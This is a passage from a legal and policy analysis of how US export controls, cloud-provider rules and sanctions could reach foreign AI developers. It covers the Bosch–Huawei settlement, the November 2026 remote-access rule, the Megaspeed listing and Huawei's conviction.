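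Whether the British company needs a licence depends on the buyer. In December 2026 the main cases were these:

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | No | Neither the country nor the buyer's headquarters triggers a requirement |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | BIS added Malaysia on 19 November 2026 |
| American company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No, if the seller reports the sale | Exclusion for companies with a US parent |
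| Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes | The parent has its headquarters in China |
| Any company in China | Yes | China is in Country Group D:5 |

The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil along with Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with buyers who could not get a licence. (Even the Japanese company would need a licence if it planned to rent out enough of its computing power to Chinese customers, under the separate control on remote access.)

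A Chinese developer could try to avoid these limits by designing its own chip and paying TSMC to make it. The advanced computing rule covers this too, since it applies to technology that a company headquartered in China develops for producing a chip. BIS also requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, it reduced the ways they can show this when the designer or its parent is in a restricted country.

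### The headquarters test

Before November 2023, a Chinese company could often buy advanced chips legally through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore, because most licence requirements depended on where the chips were going. That month, BIS began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, a group that includes China.

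In January 2025 BIS moved the license requirement based on this test, for the most powerful chips, into the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 it decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that companies could not tell whether the older requirement still applied.

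A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test still applied, reasoning that it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Data centers that already had the affected chips could keep using and servicing them "until further notice", provided they otherwise followed the rules. Sellers did not get the same protection. BIS treated the requirement as never having lapsed, so a company that had sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary abroad in the meantime might have broken the law. BIS pointed readers to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

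The headquarters test uses nationality in an unusual way. States commonly regulate their own companies abroad, but under this test the United States regulates what foreign companies may sell to Chinese companies.

### Versions that cover ordinary goods

Unlike the advanced computing rule, which covers a short list of products and nearly every buyer, the Entity List versions cover many products but only certain companies. BIS marks these companies on the Entity List with a footnote that determines which foreign-made goods they cannot receive without a licence.

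| Version | Products | Buyers or uses |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | AI chips, computers containing them and related technology | Worldwide |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | Mainly Huawei and its affiliates |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | Any item | Companies that BIS links to Chinese supercomputing and AI |
| Entity List, footnote 5 | Certain chipmaking equipment | Companies with that footnote |
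| Supercomputer | Any item | Supercomputers in China or Macau |

"Any item" still covers only items with the required link to US technology. But that link is common in electronics because many chip factories use equipment made with American technology. A Chinese AI developer with a footnote 4 designation could therefore have trouble buying ordinary network cards or memory as well as AI chips.

The seller must have "knowledge" that a footnoted company is a party to the sale, such as the buyer or end user, or that the item will go into something the company makes or orders. Knowledge includes awareness that either is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

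### Bosch's sales to Huawei

Bosch is based in Stuttgart and had revenue of about $90 billion in 2024. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its German subsidiaries sold products to Huawei without BIS licences. Bosch Sensortec sold about $70.4 million of tiny sensors, which phones, wearable devices and cars use to detect things like motion and pressure. ETAS sold about $1.9 million of software that protects the computers in cars.

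Both products were EAR99, the category for goods that are not on the US control list and that most buyers can get without a licence. But Huawei had been on the Entity List since May 2019, and in August 2020 BIS widened the footnote 1 rule to cover any sale in which Huawei took part. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) counts 109 violations and traces each product to American technology:

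- Nine of the eleven sensor models contained parts that Bosch made in Germany on machines that deposit thin layers of silicon. The machines came from a non-US company but were the direct product of listed US technology or software.
- The other two models contained a chip from a non-US contract manufacturer, whose equipment had the same kind of American origin.
- ETAS tested each new release of its software on microcontrollers from another non-US company, which were also the product of US technology or software.

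The third link is the weakest because BIS treated a microcontroller used for testing as a major component of the "plant" that produced a piece of software. Bosch might have had a reasonable argument against that in court, but it admitted the violations and settled.

The violations began when a compliance employee in Germany wrongly told Bosch Sensortec, on 25 August 2020, that the new rule would not affect products with less than 25 percent US content, as long as that content was not of certain listed types. The employee was roughly describing the *de minimis* test. The FDPR depends on how a company makes its products, so the US content in Bosch's products was irrelevant.

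Bosch had many chances to notice the mistake. A week later, a company that assembled and tested its chips wrote to explain the rule, then warned in a second message that Bosch might not be allowed to sell the chips to Huawei. Purchasing staff did not act on the warning. An American colleague sent a questionnaire about production equipment, but a senior Bosch Sensortec executive replied that the products were not affected and that his team was too busy with the global chip shortage.

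In February 2021 the supplier of the silicon machines asked a Bosch factory to certify that it would not use them for Huawei's products. A second compliance employee correctly advised that products made on the machines must not go to Huawei. The executive provided the old email instead of this advice, and the factory signed the certification.

In June 2023, a potential supplier refused to let Bosch pass its chips on to Huawei, citing a large penalty BIS had imposed two months earlier. A Bosch compliance employee dismissed the refusal as the supplier's "internal policy", and Bosch Sensortec's managing director decided the supplier was unsuitable.

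Bosch eventually discovered the problem and reported it to both BIS and the Justice Department. BIS set a penalty of $36,184,680, half the value of the sales. The Justice Department declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch give up its profits of $11,430,098. Each agency credited money that went to the other, so Bosch was to pay $36.18 million in all, with about $32.6 million going to BIS and $3.6 million paid under its agreement with the Justice Department.

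The Department of Justice closed the criminal case with a letter, *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), which credits the voluntary report, Bosch's cooperation and its hiring of 66 more trade compliance staff. The letter also treats the BIS penalty as an adequate remedy. A criminal conviction would have required proof that Bosch broke the rules wilfully, which Bosch denied. The letter does not protect individual employees from prosecution.

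### How Bosch compares with Total

| | Total (2013) | Bosch (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Bribing an Iranian official and keeping false books | Selling goods to Huawei without licences |
| Link to the United States | New York listing and a wire from a New York bank | US technology behind the production equipment |
| Criminal case | Deferred prosecution agreement | No prosecution |
| Total payment | $398.2 million | $36.18 million |

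BIS did not allege that Bosch was an issuer, that its payments passed through an American bank or that anyone acted on US territory. Total could have avoided the bribery charge by keeping payments and messages out of the United States. Doing the same would not have helped Bosch, because the factories were already tied to American technology when Huawei placed its orders.

Bosch still had good reasons to settle. It does business in the United States, and BIS made payment of the penalty a condition of every export licence and privilege that Bosch holds or might receive. If Bosch failed to pay, BIS could deny its export privileges for a year. That could cost Bosch, which depends on American software and components, far more than $36 million. A company with no American business and little need for American technology would have less reason to settle. Because Bosch settled, no court has decided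 whether US jurisdiction covers a German sensor made on another foreign company's machine.

The case is a less promising model for disciplining an AI developer. US policy was aimed at Huawei, but Huawei paid no penalty and kept receiving the sensors for four years. US officials learned of the sales from Bosch, not from their own monitoring. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* counts at least five outside companies that warned Bosch about the rule. These suppliers had their own liability to worry about, and this pressure between companies is probably the rule's main strength. TSMC has the same incentive to check who is ordering AI chips.

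Bosch's would-be supplier was referring to Seagate's penalty. In April 2023 the disk drive maker agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made hard drives to Huawei, then the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own. The drives were also EAR99 goods, and BIS based its jurisdiction on the equipment used to make them. But Seagate is run from California and listed in New York, so the United States had plenty of other leverage over it. The Bosch case is better evidence that the FDPR can make a foreign company pay.

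### Are the Entity List versions legal?

Under international law, the United States can defend the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) as a way of protecting the state. This defence is good for a chip that could train a military AI model, but weaker for an EAR99 item such as a phone sensor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets most buyers have EAR99 goods without a licence, so it can hardly claim that the goods are dangerous in themselves. The link to the United States is also remote, because American technology may have been used only to make the machine that made the product.

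The national security reply is that the danger comes from the buyer. Before the United States listed Huawei, officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments found reasonable cause to believe that it was acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Huawei makes phones, telecoms networks and AI chips, and profits from one business can pay for research in another. A government that regards such a company as a threat may reasonably want to deny it all useful goods. This argument weakens as the list grows, because BIS has to make the same case for hundreds of companies.

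The argument under American law starts with ECRA, which lets the government control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners handle them. Critics argue that this phrase refers to an existing limit, and that BIS cannot create jurisdiction over a German sensor by writing a rule that claims it. They can also point to the long-standing principle that US courts interpret ambiguous statutes to be consistent with international law where possible. Under ECRA, controls that the United States imposes alone should also be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests.

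The government can answer that ECRA expressly covers foreigners, and that Congress knew in 2018 that direct product rules had existed since 1959. But the older rules mostly covered military and other sensitive goods. In 2020, BIS introduced the version that covers any item, so Congress could not have had it in mind in 2018.

The courts have given the government some help. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile company that BIS had linked to forced labour. The judges broadly interpreted the power ECRA grants to take other necessary actions. But the case concerned who may be listed, and the court did not consider how far the FDPR extends.

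Foreign governments have few forums in which to challenge US export rules. The United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since the 1980s. It has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so a losing party can stall a ruling by appealing. A company can challenge a BIS penalty in an American court, but it would risk a larger penalty and worse treatment when it applies for future licences.

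The advanced computing rule is easier to defend than the rule BIS used against Bosch because it covers products that BIS has singled out for their computing power, and BIS has explained why it thinks Chinese companies' use of them threatens US security. A foreign AI developer would therefore have a weaker legal case against a ban on advanced chips than against a ban on ordinary electronics.

### The affiliates rule and trade bargaining

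In September 2025 BIS tried to extend the Entity List to companies it had not named. Under its affiliates rule, the restrictions would automatically apply to any company in which listed companies own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. BIS (2025) explained that the rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a firm in which one listed company held 30 percent and another held 20 percent.

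The 50 percent rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. It is easy to apply but crude. It covers subsidiaries that have never diverted anything, and a listed company can avoid it by keeping its stake at 49 percent, even if it still controls the business.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it for a year in a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. American industry needs these materials, and China dominates the supply of several of them, which gave China its own chokepoint to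 use in the negotiations.

In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites ECRA's national security provisions as its authority but gives no security reason for the delay. China announced a matching extension on the day the US notice was published. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) says that China would suspend its export controls on 16 American organisations for two more months to carry out what the two sides had agreed in their latest trade talks.

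The suspension makes little difference for AI chips, since the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It matters more for the ordinary goods that the Entity List versions cover, because a subsidiary that BIS has not listed can keep buying them.

The bargain helps critics of the Entity List versions, because a government that suspends a rule in a trade deal will find it harder to defend that rule at the World Trade Organization as a genuine security measure. But this is not decisive. The United States uses rare earths in weapons, so access to them may also be a security interest, and governments often give up one useful measure to secure another.

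A more practical problem is that BIS can suspend its export rules by notice, just as it can make them. ECRA exempts the agency from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The FCPA's ban on bribery, by contrast, is part of a statute and survived the 2025 pause. If BIS made chip sales conditional on safety tests for AI models, China could ask the US to drop the tests in the next round of trade talks.

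## Can cloud providers and data centers be made to enforce the rules?

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI developer that could not legally buy the best American chips could often legally rent them. BIS had advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export controls cover items such as chips, and a customer in Hangzhou who logs in to a computer in Kuala Lumpur receives only the results of the computer's calculations.

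This gap mattered more as BIS tightened its other rules. Under the headquarters test, a seller needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. But a Singaporean company could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary.

BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Data centers and their suppliers must now check who will use the chips and how much computing power they will get. Providers can check both fairly well, but they would be much less useful for enforcing a rule about what a developer builds, because they usually cannot see it.

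### What section 744.24 requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that the headquarters test covers, such as Chinese developers and their foreign subsidiaries. The rental itself does not require a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

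The duty therefore falls first on whoever supplies the chips, such as Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the Entity List rules that Bosch broke. If a distributor sells 5,000 chips to a new Malaysian company that has no local customers and a large deposit from Shenzhen, BIS could reasonably argue that the distributor knew who would use them. BIS expects chip exporters, foreign factories and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners.

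The foreign direct product rule brings chips made in Taiwan under section 744.24 too. Morrison Foerster adds that a foreign reseller cannot avoid the rule by putting American chips in a mostly foreign product, because the rule has no *de minimis* exception.

**Later changes of use.** A data center might buy chips for local customers and take on a Chinese developer two years later. If that puts the data center over the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if they had no part in the original sale. This part of the rule makes cloud providers responsible for their own customers.

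The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see online, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. Providers must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use the exemption, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The exemption may still be hard to police because ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develop advanced language models, and the same chips can do both jobs.

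A data center that was already above the threshold when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it keeps operating without one, it may "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips in Malaysia, but it can stop their owner from getting more. That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs each new generation of chips to compete, and much weaker for one that is content to run what it has.

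**Countries that tolerate evasion.** BIS says it will watch for governments that let companies get around the rule. Its listed responses are import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system, and it may also put the companies themselves on the Entity List. ECRA governs exports, so import restrictions would probably need another legal basis. US officials never had such a direct threat against governments that ignored foreign bribery. A government that wants to attract data centers has good reason to take the threat seriously, though it could also lose Chinese investment by enforcing an American rule against China's companies.

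### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

Nvidia's H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of either chip. About 380 newer chips with twice the TPP would also reach it.

At 40 percent of their top speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, 760 chips could do the following in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

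Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well have used more. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish figures for its V3 model of December 2024, which imply a little over 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
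|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 to 5 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 13 months |
| California's threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 10½ years |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 53 years |

So a Chinese developer could not train a frontier model within the threshold at one rented site. But it could train something like DeepSeek-V3, the base for the R1 model that unsettled American investors in January 2025. It could also test ideas on small models, adapt existing ones and run finished models for customers. These estimates slightly understate what a developer could do, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of its training. Better training methods will also let developers do more each year within the 760-chip threshold unless BIS lowers it.

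The limit applies to capacity, not total use, so it doesn't restrict how long a customer may keep the chips. A developer could rent just under the limit from each of several data centers. BIS anticipated this by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one operator gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is about 19,000,000 TPP and the operator's supplier may need a licence. If the sites aren't linked, each is counted separately, at about 6,300,000 TPP.

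Splitting one large training run between separate sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. But a developer can easily run unrelated experiments in five countries, or answer users' questions from whichever data center is nearest. The threshold is therefore better at preventing a developer from training one very large model than from running an AI business.

### One customer or all of them?

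It is not clear whether the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS's summary mentions supplying computing power to "companies", while its fuller explanation mentions access for "an entity". The word "aggregate" could simply mean adding up the TPP of the chips, so it doesn't resolve the question.

Morrison Foerster's advice fits the stricter reading better. The firm suggests that operators consider setting aside separate computing power for customers from China and the other listed countries, which would make most sense if those customers count as a group. The stricter reading also fits the rule's purpose better, because otherwise a developer could divide its order among several companies. However, BIS could deal with that by treating companies under common control as one customer.

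If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s from the same data center, each is below the limit, but together they use about 111,000,000 TPP, more than nine times the limit. A cautious provider will count them together until BIS explains whether it must. The industry can ask during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

### What a provider can see

In the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues argued that compute providers could help governments by securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers report and enforcing rules against violators. Providers already have much of the information they would need in their billing and maintenance records.

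| Question | Can the provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who signed the contract and pays the bill? | Yes |
| Who owns that company, or is using the chips through it? | Only by investigating |
| How many chips does the customer use, and for how long? | Yes |
| What is the most computing it could have done? | Yes, by multiplying chips, hours and speed |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Often, from patterns of use |
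| What are its code and data? | Usually not |
| Is the model dangerous, and has anyone tested it? | No |

Providers have good reasons not to look further. Customers pay them to keep trade secrets and personal data confidential, and many customers encrypt their work. A company that rents whole machines usually controls all the software on them. The provider can still measure electricity use and network traffic, which tend to look different when thousands of chips are training one model. But a customer that knows about the monitoring can vary its workload to hide the pattern.

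Section 744.24 mostly requires information that providers can find out, namely who the customer is and how many chips it uses. The exception is the recommender exemption, which depends on the kind of work the customer is doing.

A safety rule would be harder for cloud providers to enforce. A provider in Singapore might notice that a customer had used 10²⁵ operations, but could not tell from this whether the resulting model would help someone make a pathogen. The provider could help enforce an information rule by refusing service to customers who lacked a required document, such as a published safety framework or an auditor's certificate, but someone else would have to check whether the document was true.

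### Proposals for customer checks

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US require compute providers to "know their customers", as banks must. Providers would verify the identity of customers who used more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases. The government would adjust the threshold as AI developed, so that the checks covered frontier developers without burdening everyone else. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt similar checks.

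Their best argument is that a provider can suspend a rental at any time if a customer breaks the rules, while BIS has little power over a Chinese buyer once the chips arrive. A provider can also limit how many chips a customer uses, allowing 500 but not 5,000, for example. If the United States ever wanted to offer foreign developers computing power in return for safety measures, renting chips would work better than selling them.

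Reports to a government would also let it add up a developer's computing use across providers, which no provider can do alone. A developer that splits its work evenly among three companies shows each of them only a third of it.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The rule was still a proposal that December, when The Asia Group wrote in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that the department might update it before President Biden left office. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting requirement.

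The 2024 proposal would have applied to American cloud companies and their resellers, but not to an independent provider in Malaysia. The 2026 rule, section 744.24, affects the Malaysian provider because that provider needs American chips. But it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so the rule does not seem to apply when an American provider buys chips for a data center in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese developer.

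Customer checks also have drawbacks. Small providers may not be able to afford good investigations, which would help Amazon, Microsoft and Google take their business. Customers who dislike the checks can move to providers that don't need American chips, though there are few at the moment. According to figures cited in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

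### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering whether to give BIS clear authority over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then regulate cloud rentals directly, without having to connect them to a shipment.

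The bill would also deal with the Virginia example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to clarify that some foreign access to computers in the United States falls under export control. Providers would then need to check their customers much more thoroughly.

The Remote Access Security Act is not yet law. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. American Action Forum reports that some lawmakers want to put parts of this bill and three related ones into the annual defense spending bill.

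A provider that BIS penalised could cite the bill in its defence, arguing that Congress would not need to grant a power the agency already had. It could also point out that BIS denied for most of two decades that it had controls over cloud computing. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they may give even less weight to a reading that recently reversed the agency's earlier one.

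BIS has a good legal argument when someone is supplying chips. Export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with an item, so blocking the supply of a chip because of its intended use is an ordinary exercise of the power to control exports. Judges also tend to be wary of drawing conclusions from bills that Congress has not passed.

The answer is weaker when a data center already has its chips and accepts a new customer, because the chips have not moved and still belong to the same company. BIS has to treat the change in their use as a "transfer", which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, although the EAR have long defined it to include a change of end use within a foreign country. Requiring existing services to get a licence within 90 days raises the same problem.

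BIS goes further and makes claims about whether some earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used data centers remotely were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". As a result, a provider that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now worry about penalties for rentals it believed were legal.

Few providers are likely to test any of this in court, since they depend on BIS for new chips.

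The government may also restrict access to AI models. American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber abilities and a reported way around their safeguards. Foreign customers used those models over a network too. Officials had to deal with only one American company, which knew its customers and could cut them off.

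### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how much computing power a Chinese customer could arrange under the old rules. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes corporate records that Bloomberg obtained. Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary set up in Singapore in July 2023, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June. Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, as collateral, and customs records show that its imports of Nvidia chips began within a week.

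A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Alibaba rent computing power and that the payment was a deposit. Such deposits are common because new cloud companies often want a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, $474 million would rent about 27,000 H100s for a year, about 35 times the new threshold. The real terms may have been quite different, but an arrangement close to that size would now need a licence.

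If Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, BIS's published opinions appeared to allow it. But if chips went to China or to other unauthorised users, that would have been illegal without a licence even before November 2026. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site in Singapore that June and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

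On 23 November 2026, four days after the remote access rule took effect, BIS put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They include Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. Anyone supplying them with items subject to the EAR now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. Stanciuc notes that this may be the first time the United States has listed an Alibaba unit.

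BIS could put the companies on the Entity List without proving that anyone had diverted a chip. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Prosecutors in Total's case at least had to describe particular bribes and payments. An Entity List designation is quicker than a prosecution and needs much less evidence. That suits a risk that may be hard to prove, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

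Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to challenge the listing. Its chances in court look poor, because judges read BIS's powers broadly in 2022 when they refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's listing. BIS has not published its specific findings about Apex, so outsiders cannot judge whether Alibaba is right.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before BIS listed it. This is some evidence that a supplier can act faster than a government, although Nvidia acted only after officials asked for its records. Senior House Democrats have raised the delay with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to say by 1 December whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. EconoTimes notes that the Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

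The listing can keep new chips, spare parts and American software from Megaspeed. It does not remove the chips already in Megaspeed's data centers, and customers with current contracts may be able to keep using them. American officials would need the cooperation of Megaspeed, or of the governments of the countries where the chips are, to stop this use.

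## Could US payment systems and stock markets reach foreign AI developers?

The case against Total depended on its New York listing and a payment from a New York bank. A rule based on US listings would now cover Alibaba and Baidu but miss DeepSeek, ByteDance and most other leading foreign developers. Dollar payments are much more common than US listings, and in November 2026 they helped prosecutors convict Huawei, which has no US listing. But a payment usually breaks US law only if another rule forbids the business behind it, and no US rule forbids a foreign company from building or releasing an unsafe AI model.

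### How a dollar payment clears

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou owes a Malaysian data center $10 million. The two companies' banks are both foreign, and each keeps dollars in an account at a US bank. The payment then usually takes three steps:

1. The Chinese bank sends a message asking its US bank to pay the Malaysian bank.
2. The US bank takes $10 million from the Chinese bank's account and sends it to the Malaysian bank's US bank. It uses either Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a network that large banks own.
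3. The second US bank adds the money to the Malaysian bank's account, and the Malaysian bank credits the data center.

The dollars never leave the American banking system. That is why US authorities can claim jurisdiction over a payment between two companies in Asia.

Some dollar payments do avoid New York. If both companies use the same bank in Hong Kong, for example, the bank can make the payment by adjusting its own books. Hunton (2017) notes that US guidance on Iran from late 2016 allowed foreign banks to process dollar payments if no US financial institution handled them and nobody on the main US sanctions list took part.

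### Causing a US bank to break sanctions

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and can then freeze foreigners' property and prohibit transactions. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of these programmes.

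The sanctions on Iran prohibit US banks from exporting services there, and OFAC treats clearing a dollar payment for Iranian business as a service. Even if the bank does not know what the payment is for, OFAC can pursue the foreign company that sent the money, because IEEPA has made it unlawful since October 2007 to "cause a violation".

OFAC appears to have first used this power against a foreign company that was not a bank in 2017, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *OFAC Breaks New Ground By Penalizing Non-U.S. Companies*. CSE TransTel, a Singaporean company, had installed telecoms equipment for Iranian energy projects. It promised its bank in Singapore in writing that it would not send Iranian business through the bank, then paid suppliers about $11 million from its account there. The company paid a penalty of about $12 million.

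OFAC does not have to prove fault or intent in a civil case (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, *Sanctions*, 2024), though criminal cases require wilful conduct. IEEPA's wording also suits prosecutors better than the FCPA's, because it does not require an unlisted foreign company to act "while in the territory of the United States". But few companies have tested it in court, and according to Sanction Law (2024), it is an open question whether the statute gives OFAC jurisdiction over foreigners who cause a violation.

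### BNP Paribas

The penalties can be large. Between 2004 and 2012, the French bank BNP Paribas moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. In 2014 it admitted conspiring to violate IEEPA and an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, and agreed to pay $8.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

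French law did not generally forbid this business. But US banks could not legally clear the payments, and would have stopped many of them if they had known who was involved. BNP Paribas therefore left clients' names out of payment messages and routed Sudanese money through other foreign banks to disguise where it came from.

BNP Paribas paid about $8.97 billion, more than 22 times Total's settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions* records that nearly all of this was forfeiture and only $140 million was a fine. The forfeiture, about $8.8 billion, roughly matched the money the bank had moved, whereas prosecutors based Total's penalty on what Total had gained from the bribes. BNP Paribas's fees would have been only a small part of the $8.8 billion.

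Regulators also barred BNP Paribas from some dollar transactions for a year, a penalty that Firstpost's *BNP Paribas agrees to pay $9 bn after pleading guilty* (2014) calls unprecedented. An international bank may not survive losing all access to dollars, so BNP Paribas had little choice but to settle. An AI developer depends on dollars much less, especially if its customers and suppliers are Chinese.

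### Huawei's conviction

On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The jury acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice.

The payments part of the case concerned Skycom, a company that operated in Iran. Prosecutors said that Huawei controlled Skycom but described it to banks as just a business partner. Huawei allegedly used one bank, apparently HSBC, to clear more than $100 million connected with its Iranian business, according to American Banker's *Judge clears way for Huawei bank fraud trial*. Huawei argued that the charges were extraterritorial, but the judge let them go ahead, JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025) reports.

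This is better authority for using dollar payments against an unlisted technology company than any FCPA settlement, because Huawei fought the charges and lost. But prosecutors were also helped by Huawei's American subsidiaries, its lying to a bank, and the Iran embargo already in force. A developer that truthfully told its bank it was paying to train a dangerous model would have committed neither fraud nor a sanctions offence.

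The case also took eight years, during which Huawei became China's leading maker of AI chips. Ganglani (2026), in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*, quotes an analyst who notes that the company grew despite years of sanctions.

### Blocking and secondary sanctions

OFAC can also act against a foreign company that has broken no US law. When it blocks a company, it freezes any property the company has in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it. US banks must then stop its dollar payments. The block automatically covers any business at least 50 percent owned by blocked persons.

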